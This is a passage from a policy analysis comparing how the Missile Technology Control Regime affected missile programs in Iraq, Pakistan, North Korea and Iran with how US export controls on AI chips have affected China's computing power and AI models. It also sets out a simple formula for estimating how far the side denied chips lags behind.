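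Argentina's partners in Condor II, Egypt and Iraq, both had substitutes for the missile when the program ended. The Wisconsin Project's *Egypt’s Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea* describes how Egypt sent North Korea at least two Soviet Scuds to copy and got help building its own in return.

### Iraq's lengthened Scuds

The Scuds Iraq bought from the Soviet Union could not reach Tehran from Iraqi territory. In 1987 Iraq began testing a longer version with more fuel and a lighter warhead, which roughly doubled the range. It fired nearly 200 of these missiles at Iranian cities in 1988 and almost 90 at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. Iraq had gained range quickly, but the modified missiles were less accurate and less reliable, and many of those fired in 1991 broke apart on the way down.

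Refusals by MTCR members could hardly have prevented this, since Iraq already had the missiles and enough oil money to pay for the work. Companies from member countries had also helped Iraq's wider missile program. Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, a former consultant to two UN panels on missiles, writes in Arms Control Today's *Looking Back* (2007) that Iraq's 2002 declaration to the Security Council named nine American, seven British and one French company as suppliers of missile technology. It took the 1991 war, a UN ban on missiles with ranges over 150 kilometers and years of inspections to dismantle what Iraq had built.

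### The other claimed successes

In *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (2018), Spector lists several more programs that ended or shrank with the MTCR's help. He acknowledges that outside events also helped in nearly every case. The last column of the table below draws on Spector, Karp and Sidhu.

| Country | What it gave up | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
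| Taiwan | Satellite launcher with military uses, 1990 | It later developed cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft |
| Brazil | Two missile programs, early 1990s | Political change at home; American help with space launches before it joined in 1995 |
| South Africa | Ballistic missile and space launcher, 1994 | Political change and a safer region; it had already given up nuclear weapons |
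| Several East European states | Old Soviet missiles, 1990s and early 2000s | They wanted closer ties with the West |
| South Korea | Missiles with ranges of 300 kilometers or more, 2001 (limit later relaxed) | Permission to build smaller missiles and larger space launchers |
| Libya | Larger missiles, 2003 agreement | A wider settlement over its weapons programs |

Sidhu thinks domestic politics and better regional security mattered at least as much as the technology embargo in ending missile programs in Argentina, Brazil, Libya and South Africa. Karp replies that these successes look easy only in retrospect, since each took a concerted effort, and that the countries quit for reasons other than technical hopelessness. Karp's argument supports the MTCR as a diplomatic tool but weakens the case that denying parts was decisive. In several of these cases, offering trade, space technology or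 membership probably did more than denying parts.

### Pakistan's purchases

Pakistan had two sellers outside the MTCR, China and North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* calls China "a key contributor" to Pakistan's missile development. North Korea supplied the Nodong missile, and Pakistan tested its version, the Ghauri, in 1998. In June 1999 Indian customs officers searched a North Korean ship and found machine tools, Scud blueprints and missile parts. Ellis considers Pakistan the likely destination.

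Spector counts China's 1992 decision not to send Pakistan M-11 and M-9 short-range missiles as a success for the MTCR. But Karp writes that China supplied M-11s in 1992–1993, and Sidhu says it shipped both types. If they are right, China soon broke the promise that Spector counts as a success. In 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, China promised to halt missile exports, but its companies kept selling missile technology to several countries. China published a control list similar to the MTCR's in 2002 and applied to join in 2004, but the United States blocked its membership, partly because of the earlier sales to Pakistan.

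Western refusals may have narrowed Pakistan's choices, but they probably did not delay its first medium-range missile by much. A North Korean design spared Pakistan much of the development work that Argentina had failed to complete. Pakistan also had centrifuge technology to offer North Korea, which made lack of money less of an obstacle. Political pressure was fairly weak too. The Security Council never singled out Pakistan's missile program for an embargo, and Karp says MTCR members have to varying degrees accepted the program.

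### North Korea's long climb

North Korea started with the Scuds it got from Egypt around 1980.

| Year | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1984 | First flights of Scud copies |
| 1993 | Test of the Nodong, with a range of about 1,000 kilometers |
| 1998 | Launch of the Taepodong-1, in a failed attempt to orbit a satellite |
| 2012 | First satellite in orbit |
| 2017 | First two tests of an intercontinental missile, both in July |
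| 2023 | First test of a solid-fuel intercontinental missile |

North Korea took thirty-three years to get from Scud copies to an intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union took nine, from its copy of the German V-2, flown in 1948, to its first intercontinental missile in 1957. China took about twenty, from a copied Soviet missile in 1960 to a full-range test of an intercontinental missile in 1980. North Korea was slower, but it was also much smaller and poorer than either country and suffered a famine in the 1990s, so the comparison can't show how much of the extra time was due to export controls.

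Diplomacy accounts for some of the delay in North Korea's missile program. North Korea stopped testing long-range missiles in 1999, during talks with the United States, and did not resume until 2006. In 2000 Washington offered to launch two to four satellites a year for North Korea if it gave up long-range rockets, but the talks stalled in 2001. The pause in testing did not delay the program by a full seven years, since engineers could still work on designs and test engines on the ground.

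Analysts disagree about how much foreign help North Korea's missile program received. The long-held view was that its engineers had developed the Nodong and later missiles from the Scud, mostly by themselves. In October 2010 North Korea displayed the Musudan, a missile apparently derived from a Soviet submarine missile. Karp cites a later analysis that found North Korea had relied on Russian supplies and technology even for Scuds and Nodongs. Russia joined the MTCR in 1995, so any Russian help after that came from a member that either ignored the rules or failed to enforce them.

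In *North Korea's Missile Programme and Supply-Side Controls*, Salisbury (2018) examined why the program advanced so far despite unusually broad sanctions banning the sale of missile technology to North Korea. He highlights North Korea's skill at evading sanctions and the difficulty of enforcing them. In a 2017 article, Salisbury wrote that the tests of intercontinental missiles proved that sanctions had not prevented North Korea from developing them, but that "whether they slowed progress is debatable". He describes North Korea's buying networks as global and adaptive. He recommends better enforcement, which makes sense only if the program still needs foreign goods. In 2024 he told Newsweek that it did (RUSI, *North Korea 'Shopping for Mass Destruction', Expert Warns*, 2024).

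North Korea has kept advancing its missile program since then. It tested a larger solid-fuel intercontinental missile in October 2024 and paraded another a year later. By 2025 it was supplying missiles to Russia in return for money and possibly technology. The embargo is probably weaker now than when Salisbury examined it, because the UN's panel of experts no longer exists and its sanctions committee had no chair in August 2026.

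### Iran's move to solid fuel

Iran wanted missiles partly because it could not reliably buy combat aircraft, according to Sidhu. Denying it aircraft therefore increased its demand for missiles. Iran had also seen Iraqi Scuds hit its cities. North Korea sold Iran Scuds and then the Nodong, which became the basis of Iran's Shahab-3.

Russian organizations helped Iran's missile program in the 1990s, and the United States tried to stop them with sanctions and rewards. The rewards included permission for up to twenty Russian commercial satellite launches through 2000, worth some $50 million to $100 million each. In 1997, according to Ellis, Russia's security service reportedly cancelled a contract to develop a missile motor for Iran. In 1998, customs officers in Azerbaijan seized 22 tons of special steel bound for Iran. Robert Gallucci, the American envoy, saw steady progress in curbing Russian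 help until that summer but said progress had stopped by January 1999. These actions interrupted particular deals, but nobody has shown how long they delayed Iran's missile program.

Iran meanwhile learned to make solid-fuel missiles, spending many years on smaller motors and short-range missiles before it tested the Sejil in 2008. The Sejil has two stages and a range of about 2,000 kilometers. Argentina had failed at a similar project, with more help from Europe than Iran had but much less time and money.

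Iran was still importing some missile parts. American diplomatic cables alleged that Chinese-made graphite vanes, which steer a missile by deflecting its exhaust, were reaching Iran through North Korea as late as 2010. Karp infers that Iran's missiles depended on imports despite their distinctive designs. Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile expert, thinks instead that Iran's industry had advanced too far for export controls to stop it, so imports only sped up its progress. Even if he is right, denying Iran those imports could still have delayed its program.

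Iran fired large numbers of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The Growing Appeal of Missiles* notes. Later that October, Israeli aircraft reportedly hit plants where Iran mixed solid propellant. The mixers are large specialized machines on the MTCR's control list, so replacing them may have made Iran more dependent on suppliers again. In early 2025, the press reported shipments of a propellant ingredient from China. The Security Council's earlier bans on missile-related supplies came back into force in September 2025, along with its nuclear bans, but China does not recognize them. It is unclear how much of its missile industry Iran has kept or rebuilt since the strikes of 2025 and 2026.

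### Space launchers and shorter missiles

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can become a long-range missile with a reentry vehicle and suitable guidance. The MTCR therefore restricts space launchers as strictly as missiles. Its guidelines say they are not meant to impede national space programs that could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction, but almost any launcher of useful size could do so.

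The United States helped India's early rocket program in the 1960s, and India launched its own satellite in 1980. Its first Agni missile, tested in 1989, used the satellite launcher's solid-fuel first stage. Spector says the MTCR impeded India's long-range rockets in the 1990s. Sidhu thinks the MTCR also gave the program a new justification, since Indian officials defended the program as a way to reduce the country's vulnerability to embargoes.

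Some governments settled for cheaper substitutes. South Korea accepted shorter ranges, and both it and Taiwan developed cruise missiles. Others could develop longer-range missiles from short-range rockets that the strictest rules did not cover. Karp writes that many people in the 1980s feared a wave of countries would do this, but that the wave never came. North Korea did progress from Scuds to intercontinental missiles, but it started with a missile that was already above the threshold for the strictest rules.

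Graham and Mistry propose making launchers less attractive by offering cheap satellite launches to countries that renounce rockets. A government that really wants satellites would save money by accepting. One that wants missiles would probably refuse, but refusing would make its intentions clearer.

### Why outside suppliers mattered more

The Soviet Union helped found the NSG and usually opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, even to its allies. But it treated short-range missiles as ordinary arms and sold them widely, which no supplier had ever done with complete nuclear weapons. By the time the MTCR began, countries from Egypt to North Korea had missiles they could copy.

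Missiles have an obvious conventional use, and no treaty like the NPT forbids countries to own them, so a seller could defend a missile sale more easily than the sale of a secret enrichment plant. The buyer also did not have to accept inspectors.

These sales created new sellers, as Iran and Pakistan began as North Korea's customers and later produced missiles themselves. According to the Asan Institute's *North Korea's Missile Supply Relationship with Iran and Syria*, North Korea supplied at least seven states in the 1980s and 1990s but later dealt mainly with Iran and Syria. The institute attributes the change partly to efforts to curb the missile trade. Joshua Pollack, who analyzes North Korea's weapons, thinks falling demand mattered more. Some former buyers could by then make their own missiles, so a shrinking trade does not necessarily mean that fewer countries have them.

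The missile trade differed from the nuclear trade only in degree, since China and the Khan network also sold nuclear technology. But countries that bought Scuds received working weapons, while Khan's customers still had to build and run an enrichment plant, which Libya never managed.

### Did the MTCR cause a delay?

In *Beyond the MTCR* (2003), Mistry argues that the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) may weaken a state's determination for a while but cannot prevent it from eventually building missiles. He proposes adding regional missile-free zones, bans on flight tests and medium-range missiles, verification, and help with satellite launches. His *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003), the first comprehensive study of the regime, covers its successes and the five countries that went on to test medium-range missiles: North Korea, Iran, Pakistan, India and Israel. The book argues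 that wider cooperation and American policies of engagement and containment can halt such programs. Three years later, he and Graham still expected the MTCR to delay advanced medium-range and long-range missiles.

The number of countries with missiles is consistent with that view. *Origins and Development of the HCoC* (2022), an EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium paper, says about thirteen countries had given up their ballistic missiles by the late 1990s, while the remaining programs increasingly worked around the MTCR. About thirty countries have ballistic missiles today, but most have only short-range ones. Karp counted roughly a dozen countries considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s and at most four by 2012. The end of the Cold War could explain much of that drop.

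No good statistical study has measured how long the MTCR delayed missile programs. Mettler and Reiter, in *Ballistic Missiles and International Conflict*, wrote that there was almost no theoretical or empirical scholarship on ballistic missiles. The closest study, Barkley's *Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2008), covers 119 countries from 1967 to 1997. Barkley found that international norms arising from the MTCR made countries less likely to acquire missiles, but not by enough to offset the effect of neighbors having them. Only about the last ten years of his data come after the MTCR began, and the Cold War ended during those years. He also studied whether countries acquired missiles, including by purchase, rather than how long they took to develop them.

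Knox (2017) compiled data on every country's ballistic missiles and concluded that the MTCR had slowed their spread and kept new missile powers to fairly basic types. But a slower spread after 1987 could have other causes, and countries new to missiles would probably have started with basic types anyway. Early, Fahrenkopf and colleagues (2022), in *Climbing the Ladder*, found that between 1991 and 2015, MTCR members with land-attack cruise missiles had more sophisticated ones than non-members did. This may be because membership makes trade with other members easier, or because countries with advanced industries are more likely to join. In either case, the finding doesn't measure how long the MTCR delayed non-members.

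## What AI chip export controls have done so far

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China now has far less computing power for AI than the United States, but its best models are only months behind. Analysts disagree about how much of the gap in computing power the controls caused and whether that gap has slowed Chinese AI.

### What the rules cover

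The two main parts of an AI data center chip are logic, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic working. American rules restrict finished chips above certain performance levels, HBM sold separately, and the equipment needed to make advanced chips, including lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The rules also cover many products that foreign companies make with American technology. This matters because Nvidia, the leading American AI chip company, designs its chips but relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to manufacture them.

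The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the rules. In 2019 it blacklisted Huawei, which is now China's main designer of AI chips. The October 2022 rule went further by covering all advanced chips for China, whoever the buyer. BIS has since tightened and relaxed its controls several times, as its documents show, from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to the latest rule.

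| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | BIS stops sales of the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule | Tighter |
| December 2024 | BIS adds HBM and more chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The "AI Diffusion Rule" sets out a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Tighter |
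| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restrictions | Looser |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends for a year a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to judge sales of the more powerful H200 case by case | Looser |
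| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip could often rent time on one in another country. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around the export restrictions.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarizes the rule. Exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data center in the world that they know will provide companies headquartered in China with more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centers already above that limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to American-owned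 buyers. BIS fears that chips sold in those countries end up in China. The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

### Where China's chips came from

Analysts compare chips by converting them to "H100-equivalents", using each chip's rated arithmetic speed. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used this unit to estimate the computing power available to China from four sources.

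| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

By these figures, China bought about 86 percent of its legal foreign computing power after the controls began. The first rule restricted chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling to China. When BIS extended the rule to those chips a year later, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic power. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. The H20 is poor for training models, but its fast memory makes it good at running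 them, so H100-equivalents understate its value.

The table leaves out the H200s that China bought in 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would refuse such sales. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number of that chip sold for use in the United States. Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports that the first H200s had reached China by August.

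AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October and then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Those sales were about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter.

Beijing had meanwhile restricted H200 imports to make China less dependent on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, which would be more computing power than all the earlier legal purchases combined. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would come to only $4,000 per chip. The older H100 cost about $25,000 in cases listed in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a smuggling study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

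### How much smuggling there was

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but thought the number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's study estimated that the total smuggled through 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the AI computing power inside China.

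Epoch AI began with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Nearly nine tenths of that total comes from two cases, one involving servers made by the American company Supermicro and the other involving chips apparently missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But many smugglers are never caught. Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is discovered, which is the main reason its range is so wide.

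Epoch AI then made a second estimate from the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells. This gave about 700,000, similar to the 530,000 from the first method. ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 is within Epoch AI's range, but both studies built on the CNAS work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Trade records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled on that route.

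The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the firm's work, *SemiAnalysis* (2026), enough restricted Nvidia chips have reached China to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That would equal roughly a million H100s, or more in computing power if many of the chips are newer. The estimate also covers most of an additional year, so it does not necessarily contradict Epoch AI's.

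### Chips made in China

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-designed computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate. Its Ascend chips have depended heavily on foreign parts. Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), cites a teardown of Huawei's best 2025 chip that found logic from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled some of these parts and smuggled in others.

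Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips use several kinds of memory.

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Estimated number of chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 510,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |

Only about a sixth of the chips therefore use Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. This dependence on foreign HBM is the clearest sign that a particular control is limiting production.

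Logic limits the number of AI chips China can make less than memory does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend logic dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a logic die can't work in an AI chip without memory. Controls on lithography machines affect the quality of the logic more than the quantity. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

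### The gap in computing power

ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about a seventh of the 20 million it uses as the world total. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also arrived at 2.8 million by estimating how much computing power Chinese companies need for their models. Its author described that method as less precise and heavily dependent on guesswork.

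Epoch AI used customs and production data instead, and found that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. Excluding chips rented abroad, ChinaTalk's total is about 9 percent of the world's, so the two estimates roughly agree.

The difference between the largest Chinese and American sites is even greater. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centers. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips it probably contained. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

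The 90 percent range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028. Comparing single sites is weak evidence about national totals, because a country can spread its chips over many smaller data centers. The comparison matters most for the largest training runs, which are easier to do in one place.

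A shortage of buildings or electricity is not the main limit on China's AI computing power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. China has over two fifths as much data center capacity as the United States but, by Epoch AI's figures, only about a seventh as much AI computing power. The data center ratio is uncertain because older estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of fifteen.

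Production figures suggest that the gap in computing power is still growing. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 chips to provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's as much as 23 million. Huawei's share would be just under 4 percent, and at most 6 percent. Huawei's best chip this year does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which puts Huawei about four years behind on this measure.

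### The gap between models

China's best AI models trail America's by much less than its best chips do. The newsletter article *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) puts the American lead in models at three to six months and shows it growing to nine as the latest restrictions take effect. These are one commentator's figures, and any such number depends on which tests and models an analyst compares. Everlyn and colleagues also place China "at the frontier of the global model race", citing two recent models that anyone can download, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.

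Chinese labs have kept up partly by using American technology. Parekh lists smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies used to train their own. Training on another model's outputs can give a lab some of that model's abilities without repeating all the work behind it. A small gap between Chinese and American models therefore does not prove that chips are unimportant, because American companies paid for some of the computing that Chinese labs benefited from.

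A lab also needs chips to serve customers after it has trained a model. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A chip shortage may be limiting their revenue, but lower prices and free models could also explain much of the difference.

### The case that controls slowed China

People who think the controls are working point mainly to China's shortage of computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei has virtually no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia. It calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. On this view, Chinese labs would have trained larger models and offered them to more people if they had been able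 to buy chips freely.

This is true only if China would have bought many more American chips without controls, which is very likely. Chinese companies bought 1.5 million H20s even though Nvidia had deliberately weakened them, and smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the normal price. If China had bought a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would have received 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what Huawei is expected to make.

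Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s suggests that the Chinese government might have limited imports even without export controls, to protect its own industry. But Beijing refused them after Washington had shown that it could cut off the supply, and it might otherwise have been less worried about dependence.

One would also have to show that more chips would have led to better models or wider use, which is plausible but has not been measured. The controls have been fairly easy to get around. By ChinaTalk's central estimates, rented and smuggled chips together provide just over half of the computing power available to China. The small gap between models in 2026 therefore reflects partial controls, and does not show what would happen if Chinese labs lost access to both rented and smuggled chips.

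Rented chips may matter less for training. According to ChinaTalk, communication delays probably prevent Chinese labs from using them for large training runs. But SemiAnalysis expects the new rule to push labs towards training at home and running their models abroad, which implies that some have been training abroad.

### The case that controls sped up substitution

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy Chinese chips, while the gap between American and Chinese models stayed at a matter of months. Huawei's chip production is set to almost double this year. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for a model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips already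 run popular models and are beginning to train them.

Running a model is easier for a chip like Huawei's than training one, because running often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's best 2026 chip may match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar, although the Huawei price is a guess. The Nvidia chip does more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar. DeepSeek's live traffic is therefore good evidence that Chinese chips can replace American ones for some customers, but weak evidence that they can do so for training the largest models.

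The evidence on training is less settled. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Even if it is, Meituan might have finished sooner with Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

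Critics would also have to show that China would have replaced American chips more slowly without the controls. China was already trying to replace them before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, and its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in core components and materials by 2025. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. Crediting the controls with all the industry's growth since 2022 would ignore these earlier efforts.

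The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington argues that Beijing would have created demand for Chinese chips even without export controls, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. That is probably right for state buyers, but it is less convincing for private companies such as DeepSeek, which had little reason to struggle with unfamiliar chips and software while they could buy Nvidia's.

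The United States was already restricting Huawei before 2022, so those years are not a clean baseline either. Without any restrictions, Huawei could have kept using TSMC's factories and South Korean memory. It might then have sold more and better AI chips than it does now, while Chinese factories and memory makers received fewer orders. The controls could therefore have reduced China's output of AI chips in the 2020s and still brought forward the date when China can make good ones without foreign help.

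## How far the nuclear record applies to AI chips

Denying supplies delayed nuclear programs most when a program needed something that few companies made, could not make it at home and had no alternative ready. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so in that respect export controls suit chips better than they suited centrifuge parts. But China is much better than Pakistan or Iraq was at making things for itself and finding alternatives.

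### What makes chips easier to deny

A small team with ordinary tools could develop a simple centrifuge, but nobody makes advanced chips that way. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers make the memory and the most advanced lithography machines. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. Denial therefore requires only a few governments to cooperate. The closest nuclear parallel is the special steel and carbon fiber that Iran had trouble getting for its better centrifuges.

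Chip controls also benefit from the continuing advance of AI. A simple fission bomb is a deterrent even if other countries have far better bombs, but a lab has little to sell if its model was the best in the world three years ago. China may also overcome one shortage and then face another. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, these figures give a gap in total computing power of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028, so the gap would only halve despite the progress in memory. (Stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory makes the actual gap smaller for now.) Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic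 supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

Highly enriched uranium stays usable for centuries, so a single lapse by suppliers can have permanent consequences. Selling too many AI chips is easier to recover from, because the chips wear out and newer ones outclass them within a few years. ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips. However, models trained on AI chips remain usable after the chips wear out.

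### What makes them harder to deny

China has far more money, engineers and industry than Pakistan, Iraq, Iran or North Korea ever had. In Kroenig's study, industrial capacity mattered more than foreign help, which suggests that China will eventually replace what it cannot buy. Washington also has less leverage over China than it had over South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up their weapons programs partly because they depended on American protection. Gheorghe argues that nuclear suppliers could form a cartel only once the two superpowers had stopped competing. In the chip trade, one of the great powers is the target of the controls and has strong reasons to become a rival supplier.

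In one way, China's skill makes the controls more effective. Libya got almost no use out of the centrifuge parts it bought, but Chinese labs could use more Nvidia chips immediately, so each chip they can't get leaves them with less computing power.

The huge civilian market for AI chips is another difficulty, because a rule that shuts out a large country is expensive for the seller. The NSG kept many common goods off its dual-use list for a similar reason. The Chinese companies that are replacing the imports can also support themselves by selling chips to ordinary businesses, whereas the only customer for Iraq's uranium separators was the government.

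A company that rents chips abroad can send the finished model home over the internet, which nobody can do with enriched uranium. ChinaTalk's estimate of how much China rents is rough, partly because the four large American cloud companies would not say what share of their computing serves Chinese firms. Renting does give suppliers more control than selling, because they can cut off a tenant but can hardly recover a chip they have sold. Countries that import reactor fuel are similarly vulnerable to being cut off.

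A trained model is also easy to copy. It is a file of numbers called weights, which Barnett puts at around one terabyte for the top open models, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run it. One theft or public release can therefore undo years of denial, and no inspector could confirm that every copy had been deleted. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

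Finally, a bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, and a program with half that amount has no bomb. The benefit of computing power is more gradual, since more of it lets a lab build better models or serve more customers. A partial shortage of chips therefore still does some damage, whereas a partial shortage of uranium may only postpone the same result. But a delay can be measured only against a milestone, and there is no agreed milestone for AI.

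### A formula for catching up

The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls every year, as developers find better algorithms and data. A lab that is short of chips can therefore reach that level later with less. Suppose the denied side has a fraction f of the computing power that the leader first used to reach some capability. Its computing power grows by a factor of g each year, and the amount required falls by a factor of a each year. After t years, measured against the leader's original amount, it has f × gᵗ and needs 1 ÷ aᵗ. It catches up when the two are equal:

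lag in years = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g × a)

With the illustrative values f = 0.1, g = 2 and a = 3, the lag is ln 10 ÷ ln 6, or about 1.3 years. For a bomb, a would be close to 1 because the amount of material required hardly changes. The same f and g would then give a lag of about 3.3 years.

For AI, the value of a is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put it at 2 to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. The highest of these estimates is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at which models had reached each level with the least training so far, and got 60 by one way of averaging and 16 by another. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the efficiency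 of running models, rather than training them, improved about threefold a year.

The table below shows results for several values of a under two sets of assumptions about China. The middle column is based on ChinaTalk's figures, in which China has about a seventh of the world's computing power, and on the assumption that China's computing power doubles each year, roughly as Huawei's chip production is doing. The last column is based on single sites. Huawei's Horinger data center has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one, and Epoch AI's projection implies that Horinger's capacity will grow by a factor of about 1.5 each year.

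| Yearly fall in computing required (a) | Lag if f = 1/7 and g = 2 | Lag if f = 0.07 and g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 17 months | 29 months |
| 3 times | 13 months | 21 months |
| 10 times | 8 months | 12 months |
| 60 times | 5 months | 7 months |

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to fourteen months on Epoch AI's index of model capability, with an average of seven. CAISI, an American government center that tests AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. The formula also gives eight months when its inputs are Epoch AI's best guess and China's national share. This match only weakly supports the formula, because other defensible inputs give anything from five months to more than two years.

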